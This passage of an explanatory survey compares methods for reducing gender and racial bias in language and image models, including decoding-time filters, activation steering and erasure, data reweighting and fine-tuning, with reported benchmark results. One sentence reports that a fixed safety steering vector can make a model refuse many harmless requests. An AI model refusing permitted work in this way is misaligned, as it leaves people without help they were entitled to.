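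The rule also depends on the absolute difference between the probabilities, so it hardly affects rare words. A slur that becomes ten times as likely, rising from 0.001 to 0.01, loses only about 9% of its original probability at λ = 10. A larger λ suppresses the slur more but also damages ordinary text more. The 2021 experiments tested values up to λ = 100, and perplexity rose with λ.

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) included a method of this kind in its tests of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model. The method reduced the rate of biased decisions on BBQ from 27% to 22%, but it raised perplexity from 15.3 to 15.6 and slowed generation by about 7%. Self-Debias needs the model's word probabilities, so it doesn't work with an interface that returns only text.

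### Using a judge to choose the words

A process reward model scores the individual steps of an answer instead of only the final result. Researchers first used such models to check mathematical reasoning. Raheem treats each word as a step and prompts GPT-4o-mini to score it for fairness and fluency. GPT-4o-mini needs no extra training for this, and the method needs only the text that the generating model produces.

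The judge's scores can guide the choice of words in two ways. In *best-of-N*, the model generates several words (eight in the fill-in test), and the system keeps the one with the best combined score. In *critique and revision*, the model generates one word. If the word's fairness score is below 0.8, the judge generates a critique, for example that the word reinforces a stereotype about caregiving, and the model revises the word, up to five times.

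The table gives the average fairness scores for the 200 fill-in prompts:

| Model | Language | Unmodified | Best of eight | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Urdu | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | English | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Urdu | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
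| Gemma 3 (4B) | Urdu | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Urdu | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

According to Raheem, best-of-N did poorly because the small models tended to propose nearly the same word eight times. That would explain why the scores didn't improve, but not why they fell slightly in English. Either the eight candidates sometimes left out the unmodified model's word, or the judge's scores varied between calls.

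Critique and revision did much better, and the fluency scores also rose. But the same judge wrote the critiques, kept only the revisions it preferred, and scored the results, so some improvement in its scores was almost guaranteed. Raheem acknowledges that no people rated the words. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain a reader would notice.

Judging one word at a time also causes a problem when the bias lies in the proportions across many outputs. In one prompt, nurses look to a new lead surgeon, and the unmodified GPT-4o-mini continued with "him". The judge scored that passage 0.30 for fairness and scored versions with "her" 1.00. A single male surgeon is not a problem, and if a system replaced "him" with "her" in every such story, nearly all of its surgeons would be women. Correcting the proportions would require setting target rates and choosing at random to match them, as in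 the image methods.

Raheem also had the models write 20 words freely from each of ten English prompts, with the judge intervening word by word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with critique and revision, and its fluency score stayed above 0.78. The small models did much worse. Llama's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 with best-of-N, probably because choosing words one at a time disrupted its sentences. Raheem suggests having the judge review whole sentences instead.

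Most words in a text cannot express a stereotype, so checking every word is wasteful. Raheem therefore added a gate, which first prompts the generating model to judge whether its proposed word could reinforce a stereotype. The gate flagged 13% of GPT-4o-mini's words but 95% of Gemma's. With critique and revision, the gate increased the total number of calls even for GPT-4o-mini. Calls per word to the generating model rose from 1.08 to 2.21, while calls to the judge fell from 1.15 to 0.51, so the gate might still be less expensive overall if the judge is the expensive model. These counts treat a yes-or-no answer and a written critique as one call each, although the critique takes longer to generate.

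### COFT and its guarantee

COFT, the method of Fayyazi and colleagues, tries to make a model's next word depend less on group information in the prompt. It creates a second prompt in which neutral placeholders replace the sensitive words, such as names or terms for race, gender or religion. At each step, the model computes scores for every possible next word from both prompts, and COFT averages them:

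combined scores = (1 − λ) × scores from original prompt + λ × scores from masked prompt

The scores are logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. With λ = 0, the original prompt decides everything, and with λ = 1 the masked prompt does. Fayyazi and colleagues chose a value of about 0.6. Suppose that "yes" is four times as likely as "no" when a CV includes the candidate's name, but only 1.5 times as likely when a placeholder hides it. Averaging the logits gives odds of

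4^0.4 × 1.5^0.6 ≈ 2.2

so the name still matters, but less than before.

The second step removes words that are unlikely under either the combined scores or the masked prompt. To set the cutoff, COFT uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a threshold with a known error rate. It needs a calibration set of texts in which the correct next word is known. The cutoff works like this for an error rate of 10%:

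1. For each calibration example, COFT finds the probability of the correct next word under the combined scores and under the masked prompt, and records the lower of the two.
2. It sorts these values. With 99 examples, the tenth lowest becomes the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.02.
3. When the model generates text, COFT keeps only words with a probability of at least 0.02 in both distributions, and samples from those using the combined scores.

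COFT guarantees that the correct next word will be among the permitted words at least 90% of the time. This holds for any distribution of data, but the calibration examples and the new text must be exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same source. The calibration examples must also be separate from the test examples. If a company calibrates COFT on encyclopedia articles and uses it to assess CVs, the guarantee no longer applies unless someone can estimate the difference between the two sources and correct for it.

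This guarantee covers only keeping correct words, so a filter that permitted every word in the vocabulary would satisfy it without removing any biased ones. If the calibration texts contain stereotypes, the "correct" next word may be stereotyped too, and open-ended writing often has no single correct next word. Any reduction in bias comes from the averaging and from requiring both prompts to support a word, and only experiments can show how large it is.

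The guarantee is also an average over texts, so it could hold for 95% of texts about one group and 85% of texts about another. It doesn't cover a whole answer either. If each word has an error rate of 10%, a ten-word answer could, in the worst case, always include at least one error. Keeping the chance of any error below 10% for an answer of 256 tokens, the length limit in the experiments, could require an error rate of only 0.04% per token, which would make the filter much more permissive.

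Fayyazi and colleagues had too few calibration examples for late positions in a text, so they used one cutoff for each stretch of eight positions. The guarantee for each position therefore depends on the positions in its stretch behaving alike. If no word passes the filter, COFT uses the most likely word anyway, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The experimental results are promising. The table compares LLaMA-2-13B with and without COFT:

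| Measure | Unmodified | With COFT |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions on BBQ | 27% | 14% |
| Gap between groups in a hiring data set | 18.4 points | 11.8 points |
| School mathematics problems solved | 47.9% | 47.5% |
| Perplexity | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Tokens generated per second | 120 | 108 |

Both steps of the method contributed. The average bias score across six data sets was 0.149 with averaging alone, 0.171 with the filter alone, and 0.129 with both.

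COFT can act only on words that it masks. The prompt "The doctor picked up" contains no group term, so the original and masked prompts are identical, and averaging the model's predictions for them leaves "his" four times as likely as "her". COFT is therefore better suited to treating named groups equally than to balancing how groups are represented. A CV may also reveal someone's group without naming it, for example through a college or a club, and COFT would have to recognise and mask those clues too.

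### Adding a steering vector

The same idea that steers image models also works on the activations of a language model. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, gives a simple recipe. Run the model on a set of neutral statements and a set of biased ones, average the activations for each set at one layer, and subtract:

steering vector = average for neutral statements − average for biased statements

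Adding this vector while the model writes should move the text towards the neutral examples. Dubey used 70 statements of each kind and tested the method on GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. A simple classifier could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly from the activations, but the steered text was poor. After "Women are not suitable for", the model continued with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". In another completion, it wrote that women should let men go first. Dubey counts both as successes, but the first is barely coherent and the second is still a stereotype. Adding a vector may therefore fail to produce a sensible alternative even when bias is easy to detect in the activations.

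Applying the vector to every request causes further problems. As Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, point out for safety, a fixed vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones. Li and colleagues therefore designed FairSteer to intervene only when it detects bias:

1. They trained a linear classifier to recognise, from the activations just before an answer, whether the model was about to choose a stereotyped answer.
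2. They took 110 BBQ questions and paired each one's stereotyped answer with its neutral one. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two.
3. For a new prompt, the classifier checks the activations at one middle layer. If it estimates a probability of bias above 50%, FairSteer adds the vector.

The detector made a large difference to accuracy on BBQ:

| Model | Unmodified | Always steered | Steered only when bias is detected |
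|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

Constant steering did reduce bias. For Llama 3, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 0.7, slightly lower than the 1.5 reached with the detector. The loss of accuracy probably came from the way Li and colleagues built the vector. In their example pair, the unbiased answer is "not enough information", so the vector may partly encode a tendency to choose that option even when the question has a definite answer.

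The BBQ results probably overstate how well FairSteer would work elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested the system on BBQ after training its detector on four fifths of a dataset that combined all 58,492 BBQ questions with about 10,000 general-knowledge questions. The hundred or so examples they emphasise are only for the vector. Llama 3's accuracy still rose from 21% to 58% on UNQOVER, which they did not use to build the system, though a tendency to choose "not enough information" would help there too.

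CrowS-Pairs offers no such option, and the gains there were much smaller. The share of pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The models also continued passages about social groups, and GPT-4 scored the continuations for stereotyping from 0 to 100. The score fell from 20.3 to 14.2 for Vicuna 13B, but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama 3.

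FairSteer had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. Perplexity changed only slightly for most models, with the largest increase in Vicuna 7B, from 34.7 to 36.6. These effects are small partly because the detector seldom triggers an intervention on science questions or encyclopedia articles. The results are therefore weaker evidence of text quality in conversations where FairSteer does intervene.

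### Erasing the attribute

A steering vector pushes activations in a chosen direction. *Erasure* is meant to remove information about the attribute so that later parts of the system cannot use it. *LEACE* (2023) provides an exact method for preventing linear classifiers, such as the probes used on image models, from using this information.

According to the theorem behind the method, if men and women have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict gender from the activations better than by giving everyone the same prediction. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better. Preventing linear prediction is therefore equivalent to making the averages equal.

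LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations, measured by squared distance:

new activations = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original activations, μ is their average over everyone, and Σ describes how they vary together. The formula subtracts the average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part along the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. What remains can still contain a lot of information about the group.

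For example, suppose each person's activations consist of one number. Three men have values of 1, 1 and −2, and three women all have 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the numbers unchanged. But a nonlinear classifier could identify everyone's gender by checking whether the value is zero.

The linear guarantee is also limited, because "better" in the theorem refers to the kind of error that classifiers such as logistic regression minimise in training, which changes smoothly with the predicted probability, and not to the share of correct answers. In the example, logistic regression would learn to ignore the number and give everyone a 50% chance of being a man. But a rule that calls anyone whose number is above 0.5 a man would be right for five of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings. Ranking these six people by their number would put the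 man first in two thirds of the man-woman pairs.

*LEACE* tested the method on short professional biographies. A classifier used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to identify each person's occupation. The paper measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true occupation. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158, reversing most of the improvement.

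One likely reason is that men and women can have equal averages overall but different averages within each occupation, a distinction that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines. Suppose male surgeons average 1 and female surgeons −1, while male nurses average −1 and female nurses 1. With equal numbers in all four groups, men and women both average 0. A new classifier could still learn that high values indicate a surgeon, and it would then recognise male surgeons more often than female ones. Preventing this requires equal averages within each occupation, which means labelling both the occupation and the gender of the people used to fit the correction.

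A later variant uses each person's true group label to erase information about the group. EleutherAI, the research organisation that distributes the software, warns in its post *oracle leace* that this can give a nonlinear classifier more information about the group, because the correction differs between groups and can itself reveal which group a person belongs to. EleutherAI recommends the ordinary version for anyone who plans to train a neural network on the result, since the network could learn to use that information.

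Erasing information from every layer of a language model can also make it worse at predicting text. This happened to several models when *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Gender and race are less essential to grammar, so the experiment does not directly measure how much debiasing would harm text prediction.

### Editing activations in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks applied a related but simpler correction to the hiring models whose gaps had returned despite fairness instructions. They ran each model on artificial decision scenarios with different names and found the directions in which its activations differed by race and gender. For every token and at every layer, they then moved the activations to the midpoint between the groups along those directions:

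new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original set of activations, u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint's position along it. In the image example, plain projection moved "doctor" from a component of 6 along the gender direction to 0, which is outside the range between the two groups. This correction would subtract only 1.5u, moving "doctor" from (4.2, 4.4) to (3.0, 3.5), where its component is 4.5, the midpoint.

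Setting the component to zero worked in early tests on Gemma-2 and Mistral, but damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it could no longer give valid answers. Setting it to the midpoint instead kept Gemma-3 working. Karvonen and Marks also rescaled the activations when computing the directions, which reduced Gemma-3's loss of general ability.

The correction reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than one percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. The tests included prompts with Meta's company description, where Mistral's gap had been 11 points, and prompts for highly selective hiring at General Motors. The directions came from short artificial scenarios but also worked with real CVs and company descriptions, which is good evidence that the correction doesn't depend on one wording of the prompt.

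The correction also worked when the CV contained no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, so deleting names from the CVs would not have solved the problem. The correction removed most of the gap. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but a correction fitted to names would have had little effect if the models had been responding only to those differences.

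The cost in general ability varied by model, as the MMLU scores show:

| Model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

In tests where the models showed little bias before correction, the correction changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. It therefore did not equalise the groups simply by making the models accept or reject almost every candidate.

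MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so these scores do not show whether the correction makes longer texts less fluent. The correction also would not suit every use. An employer may want a model that treats male and female names alike, but a novelist needs the model to keep track of which character is a woman.

The tests compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because users cannot access the internals of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. An employer using one of those three models would have to rely on the model's developer to make the correction, or on prompts that failed in the same study.

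## How does debiasing during training work?

A developer who controls a model's weights can change what the model learns by altering the training data or by fine-tuning a finished model with a loss that penalizes unfair outputs.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy for skewed data is to collect more from underrepresented groups, but this is slow and expensive at the scale of modern models. Discarding data from overrepresented groups is easier but wasteful. If 90,000 of 100,000 photographs show women, balancing the set this way leaves only 20,000. Even balanced data may not produce balanced outputs, since models do not always reproduce the proportions in their training data.

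*Importance reweighting* keeps all the data but makes some examples count for more. Choi and colleagues start with a large biased set and a smaller reference set that has the desired proportions. Each photograph x in the biased set gets the weight

w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)

which compares how common such a photograph is in the two sets. Suppose women make up 90% of the biased set and 50% of the reference set. A photograph of a woman then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a photograph of a man gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Training multiplies the error on each photograph by its weight, so men and women now have equal influence.

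Nobody can calculate p_ref(x) directly for a photograph. Choi and colleagues therefore train a classifier to guess which set each photograph came from. If it gives a probability of c to the reference set, the weight is

w(x) = γ × c / (1 − c)

where γ is the size of the biased set divided by the size of the reference set. With sets of equal size, an ideal classifier would give a photograph of a man a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83, which again yields a weight of 5.

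The method's main advantage is that neither set needs group labels. The drawback is that the weights respond to any difference between the sets. If the reference photographs were brighter, the generator would also learn to produce brighter faces.

Choi and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, using a biased set that was 90% women and balanced reference sets ranging from a tenth of its size to the same size. Reweighting reduced FD by 49% on average compared with giving every photograph equal weight. Women made up 52% of a sample of 100 faces from the reweighted model, compared with 67% of a sample from the unweighted model. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased data were still necessary.

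Reweighting cannot add variety to the training data. Giving a photograph a weight of five has much the same effect as including it five times, so the model still learns the rarer group from few faces. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the groups can reduce variation in other features. Reweighting also cannot help a group that is missing from the biased set.

For text, software can write the missing examples. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced *counterfactual data augmentation*, which copies the training text, swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she", and adds the copy to the original. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), for example, "the woman cleaned the kitchen" gains a counterpart about a man. If 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she", the enlarged set has 100 of each. The method therefore produces equal shares unless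 the developer swaps only some of the text.

Swapping gendered words can introduce errors. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the software has to distinguish the possessive "her" from the object "her". It also shouldn't change "queen" in a passage about Elizabeth. The 2018 method therefore exempts gendered words that refer to a named person, but this preserves any stereotypes in those passages. *It's All in the Name* proposes swapping the names as well. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, notes that the larger data set takes longer to train on and that some swaps produce nonsense, such as a man with hot flashes from menopause. Swapping is harder for race and age because few of the relevant words come in neat pairs.

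### Fine-tuning an image model towards a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, treat fairness as matching a target distribution. At each training step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a woman. The training software then decides which pictures should change:

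1. It draws a random list of genders from the target distribution, one for each picture.
2. It assigns these genders to the pictures in the way that requires the least change. With two groups, the pictures that look most female get the "female" places.
3. It works out how often each picture would be assigned each gender across all possible lists.
4. It gives each picture its more frequent gender as a target, but ignores the picture if that frequency is below a confidence threshold.

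Suppose a batch has four pictures and the target is equal shares. There are sixteen equally likely lists. The picture that looks most female gets "female" whenever the list contains at least one woman, which happens in fifteen of them. The next picture needs a list with at least two women, and so on. With a threshold of 0.8, the result is:

| Classifier's probability of "female" | Chance of being assigned "female" | Target and confidence | Counts towards the loss? |
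|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15/16 | Female, 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 11/16 | Female, 0.69 | No |
| 0.2 | 5/16 | Male, 0.69 | No |
| 0.1 | 1/16 | Male, 0.94 | Yes |

The alignment loss is the average cross-entropy, which increases as the classifier's probability for the target falls. The first and last pictures each contribute −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105, and dividing their sum by four gives about 0.05.

Both of these pictures already look like their target gender, so this batch barely pushes the model to draw more women, even though three of the four pictures look male. That is reasonable, because a perfectly fair model would produce one woman and three men in a quarter of such batches. Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 for gender, which separate skew from chance more reliably. In a batch of 24, the ten pictures that look most female get the target "female", the ten that look most male get "male", and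 the four in between do not count. If only five pictures look female, the loss pushes five more in that direction, but if ten already do, no picture has to change gender.

Changing a person's gender could also change the rest of the picture. Shen and colleagues therefore generate a second picture from the original model with the same starting noise, and penalise differences between the two. They measure the differences with CLIP and DINO, another model that represents the content of images as numbers. In the gender experiment, the penalty has a weight of 8 if the original picture already shows the target gender. If the gender has to change, the weight is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. Another term penalises faces that do not resemble any in a set of real photographs.

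### Why the plain gradient fails

Training reduces the loss using the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, and each step feeds into all the later ones, so the effect of an early step is multiplied at each later step. If each later step made a small change 1.5 times as large, a change at the first of twenty steps would be about 2,200 times as large by the end.

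Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a simpler task, training the model to reproduce one fixed image. The loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds of training. They found that the gradient from the noisiest steps was so large and erratic that it outweighed the gradients from the other steps.

Their solution treats the noisy picture entering each step as fixed, which removes the chain of multiplications, and it gives every step equal weight. The result is no longer the true gradient, so following it is not mathematically guaranteed to reduce the loss, although it did in practice.

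### Five trained tokens

Shen and colleagues trained on prompts about 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured gender bias as the difference between the shares of men and women. They also compared training different parts of the model:

| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – |
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
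| Main network | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and main network | 0.17 | 0.80 |

A bias of 0.67 corresponds to a gender split of about 84:16, and 0.23 to about 62:38. With 60 pictures per occupation, choosing the gender in each picture by a fair coin flip would give a bias of about 0.10.

*Soft tokens* are lists of numbers that go before the prompt as if they were words. Training sets the numbers, which need not correspond to any real word. Training five of these tokens reduced gender bias almost as much as training the text encoder, although the pictures changed more. The same five tokens precede every prompt, and they move it to a point where different random starts lead to different genders. Projection methods also move the prompt, but they don't use feedback from finished pictures to find that point.

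For the other parts, Shen and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. Training the main network preserved the original pictures best and gave slightly lower bias than training the text encoder. Shen and colleagues still recommend training the soft tokens or the text encoder, because changes to the main network sometimes spoiled skin texture. The main network also learned to produce pictures that the classifier assigned to one gender but people saw as the other. Its lower bias score may therefore be partly illusory, even though a separately trained classifier was used for the final measurement.

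The target can also be unequal shares. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% of people to be old, defined as roughly 40 or over, while also balancing gender and race. The average share of old people was 20.2% in the original model. Correcting only gender and race lowered it to 14.7%, and adding the age target raised it to 24.8%. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by drawing, for example, only young White women and old Black men.

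### Balancing distances between embeddings

Generating pictures throughout training takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues' gender experiment took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors. Training on embeddings takes less computation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "doctor" at (4.2, 4.4) is 1 unit from "male doctor" at (5, 5) and 4 units from "female doctor" at (1, 2). Moving "doctor" to the midpoint, (3, 3.5), would put it 2.5 units from each.

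*LightFair* (2025) applies this idea by training only the text encoder, with LoRA. It first generates pictures of each group, such as male and female doctors, and averages each group's CLIP embeddings. It then trains the encoder until the prompt "doctor" is equally similar to both averages. A second part of the loss equalises how well the prompts "male doctor" and "female doctor" match their own pictures. A third keeps "doctor" close to the average of all the pictures to preserve its meaning. Because training does not work backwards through the denoising steps, the reported training burden is a quarter of that of earlier methods.

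Across 80 occupations, larger differences in distance went with stronger gender skew in the pictures. *LightFair* also proves that equal distances produce equal shares, but the proof relies on assumptions about how the model turns embeddings into pictures, and real models do not fully satisfy them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, training reduced gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 and racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18, where zero means equal shares.

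The method also switches encoders while generating a picture. The original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising, when the general layout forms, and the retrained encoder guides the rest. In *LightFair*'s tests, switching earlier could add irrelevant objects, while switching much later left the bias almost unchanged because the person's gender was already visible.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, who are a different team from the one behind FairSteer, leave both the text encoder and the generator unchanged. They train a small network of eight linear layers that sits between the two and adjusts the embedding. Its loss for each occupation is

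loss = L_text + λ × L_fair

L_text is the average squared distance that the network moves the embeddings. L_fair is the standard deviation of the distances between the neutral prompt and the prompts that name a group. In the example, distances of 1 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1.5, and placing the neutral prompt at the midpoint reduces it to zero. L_fair would not work alone, because a network that sent every prompt to the same point would also make all the distances equal. A detector lets prompts that already name a group skip the network.

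Training on 150 occupations took 50 minutes on one V100, an older processor than the A100. It reduced the average gender score for occupations modestly, from 0.447 to 0.363, equivalent to a gender split moving from about 95:5 to 86:14. The results for race are hard to interpret because the unmodified model scored 0.465, above the maximum of 0.433 that the paper's formula allows for its four racial groups.

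Fair Mapping is a borderline case of in-training debiasing because it uses gradient training, but only on an added component. Li and colleagues call it post-processing. The five soft tokens are also a borderline case, since they too are an added component trained with gradients.

### Preference tuning for language models

*Preference tuning* gives a language model pairs of answers to the same question and trains it to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) adapted preference tuning to remove biased reasoning.

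One dataset contains 15,388 examples, each with a question and two chains of reasoning written by GPT-4o. One chain reaches the correct answer using only the facts in the question, while the other reaches a wrong answer by relying on a shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. Some examples target shortcuts unrelated to social groups, such as judging that one sentence implies another because they share many words.

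For each chain of reasoning, C2PO calculates a score, which is the average log-probability per token multiplied by a constant. The *margin* is the score of the sound reasoning minus the score of the biased reasoning. The loss is

loss = λ × [−ln σ(margin)] + (1 − λ) × max(0, δ − margin)²

where σ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The logarithmic part resembles the loss in DPO, and its pull weakens once the model prefers the sound reasoning. The squared part keeps pulling until the margin reaches δ. With δ = 2 and a margin of 1, for instance, the logarithmic part has a slope of about 0.27 and the squared part a slope of 2, before weighting by λ. Feng and colleagues argue that this extra pressure matters because a model that only slightly prefers the sound answer may return to the stereotype when the question changes.

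After tuning with C2PO, Llama 2 13B answered 97.5% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, compared with 50.4% after ordinary DPO. However, Feng and colleagues also took training examples from BBQ, so, as with FairSteer, the high score could partly reflect a habit of choosing "not enough information".

The results on data sets outside the training examples are less encouraging. One of these data sets, WinoBias, tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out which person a pronoun refers to. C2PO scored 49.6% with Llama 2 and 50.1% with a larger model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The six other tuning methods also scored between 48% and 51%, so the models seem to have learned little about this task from any of these methods.

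Feng and colleagues also added C2PO to four other tuning methods on a smaller DeepSeek model. The model's score on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes outside the training data, fell from 60.1% before any tuning to between 46.7% and 50.5% with the combined methods. Its mathematics score rose in all four cases, from 60.5% to at least 72.6%, so the tuning had not simply damaged its reasoning. The training seems to have improved some skills without making the model generally resistant to stereotypes.

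### Setting proportions in text

Preference tuning judges one answer at a time, so it cannot require half of a model's fictional surgeons to be women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, developed a method that can set such a target. Among all the models that would meet a stated proportion, they look for the one closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence. If any such model exists, there is exactly one closest solution. When the only targets are proportions, it normally has the form

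p*(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ · φ(x))

Here a(x) is the probability the original model gives to a text x. The features φ(x) describe the text. For example, a feature can be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if it is not. The numbers λ set how strongly to favour each feature, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Khalifa and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, exp(λ) must be 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Every biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as likely relative to every biography of a man, while the relative probabilities among biographies of women stay the same. With one attribute and independent draws, this is the same distribution that the coupon collector produces by selecting among outputs.

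When there are several features, the software generates a large sample from the original model, weights each text x by exp(λ · φ(x)), and adjusts λ until the weighted shares match the targets. This step does not change the model.

The formula gives probabilities for complete texts, but a language model generates one token at a time, so Khalifa and colleagues train a new model to approximate p*. They generate texts, give more weight to those that are more likely under p* than under the model that generated them, and train the new model to make the heavily weighted texts more probable. When the new model approximates p* better than the model generating the texts, they use the new model to generate texts for further training.

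The formula meets the targets exactly, but the trained models did not:

| Biographies about | Original model | Target | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | About 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | About 20% |
| Art | About 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Khalifa and colleagues trained one model for the gender target and another for the four topics together. The second model came close to the targets for business and sports, where the share had to fall, but got only halfway to the target for science. A likely reason is that the original model rarely generated text about scientists, so training began with few examples to learn from.

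### What training can guarantee

Training can reduce the average loss on the prompts the developer uses, and the developer can measure the reduction. But training does not guarantee the proportions for any new prompt. Even when the average loss is low, individual prompts can have large errors, some of which may lean towards men and others towards women.

Shen and colleagues found that the prompt's wording can matter a lot. They measured racial bias as the average difference in share between each pair of racial groups. When they corrected gender and race together, racial bias fell from 0.42 to 0.09 for new occupations in the sentence template used for training, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for 40 more varied prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The correction extended to new occupations, but much of it depended on the template. *LightFair* had a similar problem on varied prompts,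 reducing gender bias only from 0.61 to 0.48.

Adding more kinds of prompts to the training data helps reduce bias on new prompts. In a later experiment, Shen and colleagues included 150 prompts with varied styles and contexts, along with prompts about sports and personal descriptions. On new prompts with varied styles, racial bias fell from 0.37 to 0.19. But they also noticed more pictures that blended male and female features. Some prompts will also always be unlike those in the training data.

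Corrections can also alter pictures that the developer did not mean to change. Shen and colleagues tested their corrected model on prompts from ordinary users, and most of the pictures closely resembled the originals, but some cartoons became noisier and a picture of the rapper Snoop Dogg looked less like him. For a painting of "a beautiful woman", a prompt for which the training loss specified no outcome, the model drew more Asian women but no more Black or Indian women.

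A developer can estimate a model's average bias on one kind of prompt by testing it on a random sample of new prompts of that kind. The estimate comes from the test rather than the training, and the developer can infer little from it about any single prompt. They would have to repeat the test if users began to write different prompts.

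## Which performs better, debiasing after training or during it?

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best methods of both kinds produce nearly equal numbers of men and women. Neither kind is consistently better on race, age or unfamiliar prompts, and different teams have got very different results for the same method. Most direct comparisons come from researchers proposing one of the methods they compare.

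### Steering and fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Zaleska and colleagues compared their method of steering self-attention layers with fine-tuning and other steering methods. The table gives FD measured against equal shares of two genders, three age groups (0–19, 20–59, and 60 or over) and four racial groups. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for the gender test. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, and lower is better.

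| Method | Kind | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Shen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |
| Zaleska and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 | 144 |
| Distribution guidance | Steering | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 152 |
| Latent Direction | Steering | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129 |
| DiffLens | Steering | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 113 |
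| Zaleska and colleagues | Steering | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122 |

Latent Direction and DiffLens both steer at the network's bottleneck. DiffLens first trains a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that splits the activations into separate features, then adjusts the features linked to the attribute.

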